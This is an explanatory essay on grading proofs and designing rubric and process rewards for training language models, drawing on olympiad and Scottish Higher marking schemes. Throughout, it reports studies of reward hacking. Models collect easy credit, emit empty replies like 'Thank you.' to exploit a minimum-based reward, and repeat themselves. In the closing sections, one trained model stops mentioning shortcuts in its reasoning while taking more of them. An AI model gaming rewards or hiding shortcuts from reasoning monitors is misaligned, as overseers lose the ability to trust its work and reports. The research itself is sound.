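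These figures probably overstate how much the schemes help, because the experts had marked with the same ones. When the researchers replaced the schemes with new ones that Gemini wrote from the same prompt, o3's error rose from 0.964 to 1.156, and with schemes written by o3 it was 1.196. (The paper calls the original schemes human in this comparison, but Gemini wrote those too.) Adding the original schemes to the reference solutions had reduced o3's error by 0.37 points, while adding Gemini's new ones reduced it by only 0.17. About half the benefit therefore came from using the same schemes as the experts. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have drawn their marks towards those of model graders.

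The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, each based on the scheme and the reference solution. Its average error was 0.926. It marked 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that it had marked badly. Some had received too many points because their sections and lemmas resembled the scheme, even though the central claim was false.

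Others had lost points twice for the same flaw. A conceptual error can keep a proof from earning several checkpoints and also trigger a deduction for a major error, which can reduce a solution with substantial progress to zero. The researchers' example is a Putnam solution by DeepSeek-R1 that handled several cases correctly but ended with the wrong expression.

A scheme can avoid penalizing the same flaw twice by capping the total instead of subtracting from it. In the scheme for one USAMO problem (the American national olympiad), a lemma is worth two points and a flawed lemma caps the total at five. A student who earns everything except the lemma already has five points, so the cap removes nothing more. With a two-point deduction, the student would lose four points for the same flaw.

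### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could pick out good proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The proofs ProofGrader chose had an average expert mark of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a binary grader, which could only call a proof correct or incorrect. Choosing the proof with the highest expert mark for each problem would have given an average of 4.62. ProofGrader also did better than tournaments in which o3 compared proofs in pairs.

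A finer scale helps when no completely correct proof is available. Ma and colleagues report that experts and the fine-grained grader both gave 6 points to a proof for a 2025 IMO problem. The binary grader rejected it because of an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim, so the binary score would not distinguish this proof from nonsense.

The scale does not explain the whole gap, though, because the binary graders had no mark scheme. A grader that used the 0–7 scale without any materials did much worse than graders that had a scheme. Like the test by Lightman and colleagues, this one only ranked finished solutions.

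### Schemes as training rewards

Qu and colleagues used such marks for training. Gemini 3 Pro wrote schemes in the style of Ma and colleagues for about 5,000 olympiad problems, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked the proofs. The 4-billion-parameter model they trained had already learned to imitate a much larger model's proofs. Training with GRPO then raised its score on ProofBench problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, and its accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems with checkable answers from 57.5% to 67.5%.

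On a third test, IMO-ProofBench, the score rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%. The grading prompt for that test, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), lists only the levels 7, 6, 1 and 0. A solution can usually earn the 1 only for progress that the guidelines name. The gain may have been small because training taught the model to collect more checkpoints, which count for much less on this scale. The model must have learned more than this, since its final answers improved too. An experienced evaluator who read a sample of the proofs found no clear sign of reward hacking and mostly agreed with the automated marks.

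Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used schemes outside mathematics. From a collection of scientific and technical documents, a model generated about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. The judge also saw the source passage and the rubric, much like an examiner with an answer key. If the judge gives s_j points for criterion j, which is worth w_j, the reward is the share of available points:

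$$r = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

On questions that the researchers had kept out of training, the average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A model that had learned from example answers reached 41.8%. Bhattarai and colleagues also tested the trained model on four benchmarks unrelated to the documents:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
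| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The mathematics gains are small. The science gains are larger, but GPQA questions have four options, so the original model was doing no better than guessing. All the results come from one training run, with no comparison against a single overall score from the same judge, so they do not show that dividing the reward into criteria caused the improvement. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the held-out scores, so the rise to 71.7% could partly reflect reward hacking, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge. They did not check the judge against human markers.

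### Credit for work that is not there

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that judges often give marks for things a response does not contain. In one medical example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to have check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One mark requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge awards the mark. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

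To measure it, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned a particular mark during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the mark was for, leaving the general statements in place. When the judges marked the edited responses, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the marks it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. As a control, the researchers deleted general statements instead and kept the required content, and the judges gave 93.1% and 95.0% of the marks respectively. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, unless GPT-5.5 often failed to remove all of it.

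Such errors can reverse the direction of training. Suppose one of four responses performs a required action and the responses are otherwise equal. With correct marks of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first response a credit of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the judge wrongly gives two of the others a mark of 1, those two get +0.58, the same as the first response, so training reinforces their omission as strongly as the action. In Fan and Yoon's experiments with a fixed rubric, the training reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave the responses lower and lower scores.

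To address this, the researchers have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between stages of training, a model also rewrites ambiguous criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". This applies Chen's rule against name-dropping in another setting. The researchers accept a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on other responses and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained fails most often.

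Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher with this method than with ordinary GRPO. The advantage over the best of three other training methods was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the researchers ran each configuration once. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard, another medical test, by 1.2 points, and keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2.

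The final rubric was not much use by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model with it, without changing it further, HealthBench-Hard accuracy was 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. They suggest that the rubric had come to suit the errors of a model late in training. An olympiad captain can trial a mark scheme once because the scripts do not change afterwards, but a model's responses change as it trains on the scheme, so one trial at the start may not be enough. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects before training, and presents it as a complement to safeguards during training.

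Fan and Yoon's experiments are all medical, and a missing equation may be easier to notice than a missing question to a patient. But their deletion test would be easy to adapt to mathematics. One could remove the lines where a solution applies Dirichlet's theorem, keep the sentence that names the theorem, and see whether the judge still gives the mark.

### How much detail to include

Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical argument for having many items. Suppose the judge makes an independent random error on each criterion, with variance τ² when each criterion's score runs from 0 to 1. The variance of the total reward is then

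$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For seven one-point items, M_eff is 7. For one four-point item and three one-point items, it is 49/19, or about 2.6, so a single misjudgement matters much more. Olympiad schemes give most of the credit to the main idea despite this risk. The argument does not apply to errors that all go in the same direction. For example, a judge that tends to reward mentions of the right topic can make that error on every item, however many there are.

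How much detail a grader can use depends on its ability, and a generic scheme relies more on the grader's judgement. Ma and colleagues either allowed graders to match a valid alternative argument to equivalent checkpoints or told them to follow the scheme literally. o3 marked more accurately with the flexible instruction (an average error of 0.96, against 1.10 with the literal one), while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the literal one. Likewise, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller graders may need more precise rubrics, while larger ones can manage with coarser descriptions.

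Some models grade worse when they are given a mark scheme and a reference solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and planted errors that matched deductions in the mark scheme. On average, graders agreed more closely with experts when they had the scheme and a reference solution, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without them. These two models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead. This matters for training, where researchers tend to use small graders to save time and money.

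Better grading cannot repair a rubric that leaves something out. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the gains in that work were concentrated in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present. A longer list of things to include would probably make the problem worse. Items for likely errors, like those on Chen's list, at least give the grader a reason to examine the content of what is included.

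For mathematics, the evidence favours using a few problem-specific items. The problem-specific rubric model in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* was better than an existing PRM or a yes-or-no verifier at catching right answers with flawed reasoning. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, when only rubric size varied, reasoning tasks did better with focused rubrics, while broader ones helped when a task required wide coverage of evidence. The prompt in *RefGrader* (2025) divides the seven points among a solution's key insights and suggests larger deductions for omitting steps that are hard to find, so a model cannot earn much by writing out routine algebra.

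A training scheme can also be detailed without being a fixed checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly removes some criteria at every training step and marks all responses to the same question on the rest. Because any criterion may be missing, it is harder for the model to exploit the reward with a template.

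## Adding up marks without inviting exploitation

The writer of a mark scheme also has to decide how the items combine. School mathematics usually just adds the marks. The Scottish tangent question has four one-mark items, and a candidate who earns two of them gets two marks. Olympiad schemes often combine items differently, so Chen advises captains to state how they add.

### When two and two make seven

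For a problem with two parts, an olympiad scheme may give two points for either half and seven for both, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7". Let a be 1 if the contestant has solved one half and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for the other half. The score is then

$$2a + 2b + 3ab$$

so three of the seven points depend on having both halves. Chen has also seen schemes of 3 + 5 = 7 and 1 + 1 = 7.

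A contestant who makes several small observations often gets points only for the most valuable one. If a scheme lists four starting observations worth 1, 1, 1 and 2 points, a contestant who makes all four may get 2 points instead of 5, according to *Contest Rules FAQs*, a page on Chen's website. Deductions can work the same way, so a complete solution with several small mistakes loses points only for the worst one. A step can also earn nothing on its own even though omitting it loses a point. For example, a contestant may get nothing for writing only the base case of an induction, but lose a point for leaving it out of an otherwise complete proof.

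These rules leave a gap in the middle of the scale. Solutions that essentially work get 5 to 7 points and the rest get 0 to 2. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare, and graders mostly use them for two-part problems or for scripts they can't place on either side. A contestant's total is therefore about seven times the number of problems solved, plus or minus what the FAQs call "pocket change". Chen doesn't want someone who solved one problem to finish behind someone who solved none but picked up more than seven points in partial marks. American contests are traditionally among the strictest about this, and the IMO is more generous.

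The published scheme for the 2021 USEMO problem about the divisors of 2ⁿ − 1 has no additive items. The table shows the marks it gives to some possible scripts that follow the factorising solution, and the marks those scripts would get if the same items were added.

| Script | Published scheme | Ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list of values of n, no proof | 0 | 0 |
| Proves that one of the factors is a square | 2 | 2 |
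| Proves that and the next milestone | 3 | 5 |
| Complete, but never says that the values work and leaves a claim about squares unproved | 6 | 5 |
| Complete and correct | 7 | 7 |

The published scheme gives the unfinished proof fewer points than simple addition would, and gives the finished one more. The correct list earns nothing by itself, while a complete solution with a wrong list loses one point. The final answer therefore affects the score only if the solver already has the method, much like a school accuracy mark.

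Some USEMO schemes do add marks for separate items. In the scheme for a hard geometry problem from 2020, three items are worth 1, 1 and 2 points, and the points for any two of them are added together. A fourth item, a comment about the centre of an enlargement, is worth nothing by itself. All four together make a complete solution, which gets 7 points rather than the sum of 4.

### Collecting crumbs

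Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, argues against additive olympiad schemes in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024). The post begins with a simple picture of marking, in which a scheme only has to rank finished scripts. On this view, it doesn't matter whether half a solution scores 2 or 4, as long as it scores more than no progress and less than a full solution.

Chen thinks this picture is wrong in two ways. First, organisers add the scores from six problems, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order. The second and more serious mistake is to treat the contest as a single event. Contests repeat, and this year's marking schemes are likely to resemble last year's, so contestants and coaches learn what earns points.

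If incomplete work earns very little, a contestant who knows the scheme still does best by solving as many problems as possible, and any partial points come from work they were doing anyway. Chen calls a scheme exploitable when "knowing what the rubric is encourages you to do something else". The contestant needn't have read the scheme for the current problem, since reading a hundred earlier schemes by the same person would be enough.

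Chen expects generous marking schemes to be easier to exploit, because each extra item gives contestants another target. Someone who doubts they can solve anything may work through n = 1, n = 2 and other special cases without trying to solve the problem. An experienced contestant may give up on the hardest problem of the day and search it for easy observations. Anyone who knows that "find all" problems split into two halves can look for the easier half. Under the 2 + 2 = 7 rule, the easy halves of two problems earn 4 points together, well short of the 7 for one complete solution. If each half were worth 3 or 4 points, they would earn 6 to 8.

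In the post's most persuasive example, two students see that coordinates could in principle solve a geometry problem. Alice works out that the algebra is too ugly to finish in time and abandons the approach. Bob starts calculating, fills five pages, realises that the expressions are hopeless and writes "simplifying, we get the desired result". Alice showed better judgement, but a marker can't see that on the page, and by tradition neither student gets any points at the IMO. If Bob earned points for his calculation, coaches would have to train students to write out calculations they don't expect to finish.

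A school examiner would probably give Bob some credit for a valid start. This is easier to defend in a school exam than in an olympiad, because setting up standard calculations is part of the course. A candidate who learns from old mark schemes to write down the gradient of a radius has learned some of the syllabus. Olympiad problems are supposed to be new, so a habit of writing down likely items from a mark scheme has much less value beyond the contest.

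Chen is therefore comfortable with the USEMO publishing its marking schemes in full, because they seem safe to know, but is less comfortable with publishing the IMO's. The scheme for a 2018 IMO problem gave a point for proving that no number in a sequence could be zero, and Chen's first thought as a coach was that students would now have to be told about such items.

### The same marks in a training run

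The picture that Chen rejects is accurate when researchers use a reward model only to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions. Only the order of the scores matters then, and the model that wrote the solutions never learns from them. Training is closer to Chen's repeated contest. The model in training usually doesn't see the marking scheme, but it learns from the marks on thousands of its own solutions, so it can learn to exploit the scheme without intending to.

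The distances between marks then directly affect the credit that GRPO assigns. Suppose that one of four rollouts solves a two-part problem, two solve half of it and one fails entirely. The first two rows of the table show the credit when a half is worth 4 points and when it is worth 2. The other rows show the credit when at most one rollout scores.

| Marks of the four rollouts | GRPO credit |
|---|---|
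| 7, 4, 4, 0 | +1.31, +0.10, +0.10, −1.51 |
| 7, 2, 2, 0 | +1.64, −0.29, −0.29, −1.06 |
| 7, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With the additive marks, training reinforces half-solutions even though a complete one is available. With the olympiad marks it discourages them.

The last row corresponds to the usual objection that strict schemes discourage contestants who solve few problems. For this reason, Chen reluctantly allows some easy points on problems 1 and 4, but would rather set four problems instead of three, with two of the four easy. A model can't get discouraged, but GRPO provides no training signal if every rollout gets zero.

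This still happens to strong models on hard enough tasks. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 puzzles about how a chess position could have arisen. Seven of them require a legal game of an exact length, with a reward of 1 for any valid game and 0 otherwise. On five of these seven, the model scored zero in all four attempts, two of which used code. On one puzzle, both attempts with code reached the right position, but in 47 single moves instead of the required 45. A game of the wrong length could earn 27.5% on a separate rubric, which Pricope used only for diagnosis. Pricope didn't train a model, but if the zeros had been training rewards, the model would have learned nothing from them about those puzzles.

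The other five puzzles in the set have additive rewards, with a cap of 0.90 if the ending is wrong or the proof is incomplete. One response falsely concluded that its position was impossible and still earned 47% for valid deductions. An olympiad scheme would usually limit such a response to two points out of seven, or 29%.

Some partial credit is therefore useful in training, but GRPO undermines the olympiad method of keeping it small. The third and fourth rows of the table are identical because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every other attempt in the group scores zero, an attempt that scores one point gets the same credit as a complete solution would. On problems that the model never solves, partial credit is the whole reward, and training strongly reinforces the habit of collecting it. If the method only subtracted the mean, the complete solution would get a credit of 5.25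 and the one-point attempt 0.75. Chen's other remedy, using easier problems, also carries over, because the model sometimes solves them and they provide a signal without adding items to exploit.

### Four ways to combine step scores

Users of a PRM need an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the step scores into one score. For scores s₁, …, s_n, the common rules are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i s_i$$

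Suppose solution A has three good steps and one bad one, scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, while solution B has four fairly good steps that score 0.7 each.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.90 | 2.80 | A |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.70 | A |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.24 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |

When step scores are summed or averaged, good steps can make up for a bad one. That suits a school exam, where each mark records a separate achievement, but one false step can invalidate a proof however good the others are. Multiplying the scores is suitable when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step.

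A sum can also behave like a product if the scores are on a logarithmic scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, −1.93 for A and −1.43 for B, so B now scores higher. No aggregation rule corrects a PRM that rewards steps that merely look plausible, and the textbook warns that a model trained with one may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

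The same choice arises with rubrics. The standard reward, as in Bhattarai and colleagues' work, is a weighted share of the available points, sometimes with negative weights for behaviour to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a response can then miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. An alternative, conjunctive grouping, treats several criteria as a single item and gives credit only if all of them hold. The olympiad rule 2a + 2b + 3ab combines the two approaches, with a small item for each half and a conjunctive item for both.

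### What a summed reward did to the solutions

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the sum and the minimum of step scores as training rewards. According to the paper, researchers who use PRMs typically rank finished solutions by their minimum step score. But when training a model, they usually give each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, which is the standard definition of value in reinforcement learning. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too.

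They trained their PRM on PRM800K, and it found first errors slightly better than the best PRM previously reported on ProcessBench (57.5 against 56.5). The problem was how training used its scores. The table follows a nine-step solution from one of the runs. The model spent the first three steps thinking about how to approach the problem and the other six solving it, with several mistakes. The credits shown are from before any comparison with other rollouts.

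| Step | PRM score | Sum | Exact minimum | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
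| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

With the sum, all three thinking steps get positive credit and all six solving steps get negative credit, including the two that the PRM scored highly. An update then makes the model more likely to think about the problem and less likely to attempt it. Thinking steps are safe because general remarks about strategy are seldom wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms wrote seven headed steps with advice such as using multiple-angle identities, but never calculated anything, which is a more extreme form of the crumb collecting Chen describes in contestants.

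The exact minimum gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and zero to the steps after it. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one, while the later ones don't affect the minimum. PURE approximates this by reweighting each score r_i before the usual summing:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get more weight, and as T approaches zero only the lowest one counts. The last column of the table uses T = 1, and the largest penalty falls on step 5, the first mistake. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, which is closer to the exact minimum. The minimum stays within the range of a single step's score, whereas a sum can grow with the number of steps.

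Neither rule gives the marks an examiner would. The sum withholds credit for two sound solving steps, and the minimum penalises every step up to the worst mistake, much as an outcome reward does. A reward for correct prefixes would at least avoid penalising the first four steps.

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed rewards, the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average accuracy on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding an outcome reward for some of the problems did not prevent this. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoints had these average accuracies:

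| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| PRM with minimum | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| PRM with minimum, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

The PRM runs also reached the same accuracy as the outcome-reward runs on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps.

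The difference between the sum and the minimum is too large to be noise. The advantage of adding answers to the reward is less certain, at least for the first model. Most of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where the model got 33 right with the mixed reward and 24 with each of the other two. On the other four tests, all three rewards averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixed reward still scored highest for all three models, but its more important benefit was stability.

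There is also evidence from medicine that compensation is dangerous. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the minimum with the mean when training on medical exam questions. With the mean, the PRM's reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's, whereas with the minimum, accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. The paper's explanation is that a model can dilute a weak step by adding strong ones, which raises the mean but not the minimum.

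### Answers with nothing wrong in them

The minimum can also be exploited, because it rewards the absence of mistakes and a response can avoid mistakes by containing no mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM scores alone, even the runs that used the minimum eventually failed this way. In the main run, this happened at training step 270, when the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM reward kept rising. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Their PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score didn't depend on whether a solution followed.

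Positive marking avoids this difficulty because a blank script earns nothing. An olympiad marker checks whether the problem is solved before looking for deductions. Scoring by the minimum only makes deductions, without that first check. Supplying reference answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems restored a version of the check, and the run stayed stable.

A different hack came from the way the researchers compared rollouts. They subtracted the average reward per step as a baseline, so solutions with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps. Its whole solution then counted as one step, as also happened in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments. One such solution put a triangle's corner in the wrong place and gave a median of √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed the hack by computing the baseline over tokens.

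Even with the mixed reward, training collapsed at step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores. Four steps earlier, some long, highly repetitive solutions had begun to reach the right answer, so the answer checker rewarded them, and the model quickly learned to repeat itself. Giving zero reward to solutions that a repetition detector caught didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating the same content in different words.

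*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a related failure that can occur without a faulty reward model. In one experiment, a small model received two easily checked rewards, one for a correct answer and another for keeping the response below a length limit of 200. The model learned to be brief nearly every time, but its correctness collapsed even as the combined reward kept rising. The paper reports the same pattern across several models, tasks and aggregation rules, and attributes it to symmetric aggregation, in which no reward has priority over another. School marking schemes avoid this symmetry when they make the accuracy mark depend on the method mark. A comparable reward would credit brevity only when the answer was correct.

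### Finding the weakest step from the answer

The minimum can also help train the PRM itself. Researchers want a PRM to learn which step was wrong from the final answer, without human labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing approaches. One fits the sum or average of the step scores to the outcome, which treats every step as equally responsible. The other, used by Math-Shepherd, bases a step's score on what comes after it.

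Jia and colleagues instead assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. After each step t, their PRM estimates the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. The highest p_t should match the outcome. This is the minimum rule with a maximum in place of the minimum, because the scores measure error rather than quality.

Training on the exact maximum failed. The end of a solution already contains everything needed to judge the whole, so the PRM learned to make a meaningful prediction there and gave trivial values at all the earlier steps. The researchers therefore used a softened maximum:

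$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.90. The softened version gives 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Every step keeps some weight, so training still pushes the PRM to assess all of them, but steps with higher error probabilities count for more. Jia and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and with a small enough α, the best classifier under this rule is the one that labels every step correctly. In practice, a very small α concentrates learning on too few steps, and they used α = 1 for their main results.

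On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.2, against 38.1 for the best other method that learned only from outcomes. Its lead came from the easier problems, and the other method did better on the two olympiad-level sets. A 3-billion-parameter version had a larger lead, 37.6 against 30.9, and scored higher on three of the four sets. When the 7-billion-parameter PRM picked the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions, average accuracy was 55.2%, against 54.2% for the next best PRM and 50.2% for a majority vote.

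These scores remain well below the 57.5 that Cheng and colleagues' PRM reached with human step labels. The assumption is also only approximately true. When a model reaches the right answer through invalid working, as models did in the study by Mang and colleagues, the PRM gets a faulty solution labelled as sound. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave training a solver against their PRM as an open problem because of reward hacking.

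### Training on the written reasoning

All these rules assume that the written steps show how the model reached its answer. A reward can weaken that connection, as a small training run at Google shows. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses this run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a collection of forum posts, quotes the figures. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, or reward hacks, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures cover the same solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

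In a comparable run without this access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. That pressure may not have caused the extra shortcuts, which could have become more common anyway as the model learned what would earn its other rewards.

An olympiad marker who deducts a point for an unproved claim finds the gap by reading the proof, whether or not the contestant admits to it. Writing "simplifying, we get the desired result" doesn't hide a gap from a marker who checks the algebra. A reward that depends on what a model admits in its reasoning is easier to exploit, because the model can remove the admission and keep the shortcut. Step-level rewards create similar pressure to conceal mistakes whenever the grader can detect admitted ones more easily.

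## Correct work that follows a mistake

After finding a mistake, a marker still has to decide what the later lines are worth. School examiners usually give follow-through credit, also called error carried forward, for later work that is correct given the earlier wrong result. People who label model solutions more often stop at the first error or count everything after it as wrong. The choice affects most of a failed solution. In the rollouts that Liu and colleagues examined, an average of 34% of the steps came before the first error.

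### Follow-through in the exam hall

Qualifications Scotland tells markers of the Higher to mark all the working after an error, even when a fundamental misunderstanding shows early in the response. In the logarithm question, log₂ x + log₂(x + 2) = 3, the candidate who thinks that 2³ is 6 appears in the marking instructions as Candidate A:

log₂(x(x + 2)) = 3
x(x + 2) = 6
x² + 2x − 6 = 0
x = −1 + √7

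The second line earns nothing and the others earn a mark each. Candidate B confuses 2³ with 3², so solves x(x + 2) = 9, and also gets three marks out of four. Both candidates lose one mark, however far the mistake moves the answer.

Candidates D and E do much worse. Both write log₂(x(x + 2)) = log₂ 3, wrongly turning the 3 into a logarithm. Candidate D then writes x(x + 2) = 8, which is the intended equation but doesn't follow from the line before, and keeps only the first mark. Candidate E cancels the logarithms, gets x(x + 2) = 3 and solves the quadratic. Each of these steps follows from the one before, but E also gets only one mark, because the marks for the quadratic are available only to candidates who reach it by applying the laws of logarithms. Follow-through marking in an exam therefore credits less work than checking each line against the previous one would.

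To earn marks, working that follows a mistake must also be about as hard as the working in the mark scheme. Suppose a candidate has to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0 but copies it as x − 4x + 3 = 0 and gets x = 1. The candidate loses one mark for the copying error and another for the solution, because there is no longer a quadratic to solve. A candidate who drops the square in the same way but then writes (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0 keeps all the marks, because they evidently worked with the right equation.

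In one differentiation question, correct work after a mistake earns credit only if the mistake isn't in the method. Candidates must find the gradient of y = 2x + 4√x at x = 9, which is 8/3. One response differentiates the second term but gets the power wrong and ends with 56. It still earns the mark for evaluating the gradient. Another response integrates the second term and ends with 74. It doesn't get that mark, although its substitution is just as accurate.

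In "show that" questions, markers normally withhold the last mark if it would depend on an earlier error. Candidates can see the required result in the question, so one who reaches it from a wrong line is more likely to have made a second mistake or forced the working to fit than to have worked correctly from that line.

Candidates lose marks for an error only once within a question, but they lose marks again if they repeat it in another question. For example, a candidate who leaves the labels off two vectors in the same proof loses one mark. ProofGrader, by contrast, sometimes took points off twice for one flaw.

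Follow-through also depends on what the marker can see. In a question on completing the square for 2x² + 20x + 3, two candidates reach the same wrong answer, 2(x + 10)² − 197. One shows the faulty factorisation, 2(x² + 20x) + 3, and gets two marks out of three for working correctly from it. The other leaves out that line and gets one mark, because the marker can't see what the later work follows from.

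The rule can be absurdly generous. In one response to a trigonometry question, a candidate misapplies Pythagoras' theorem and gets √194 for a side that should be 12. This makes sin q equal to √194/13, or about 1.07, although no sine can exceed 1. The candidate loses the mark for sin q but can still earn marks for using it to get sin(p + q) = (20 + 3√194)/65. Under the instructions, markers must not penalise impossible sines anywhere in the question. This is kind to a candidate who is short of time, but training a model on the same rule would give it little incentive to detect that something had gone wrong.

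### Four ways to label the same solution

The table labels Candidate A's solution under four conventions.

| Line | Outcome only | First-error label | All later steps wrong | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂(x(x + 2)) = 3 | 0 | correct | correct | 1 |
| x(x + 2) = 6 | 0 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| x² + 2x − 6 = 0 | 0 | none | wrong | 1 |
| x = −1 + √7 | 0 | none | wrong | 1 |

If some other attempts succeed, an outcome reward makes all four lines less likely, including the one that correctly uses a logarithm law. A first-error label avoids penalizing that line and discourages the claim that 2³ is 6. It doesn't cover the algebra that follows, so the reward designer has to decide how training should treat those unlabelled lines.

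Counting all later steps as wrong discourages the third line, even though it correctly rearranges the second. It also trains a PRM to predict whether anything has gone wrong so far, rather than the quality of each step. Identical pieces of algebra can get opposite labels depending on what came before.

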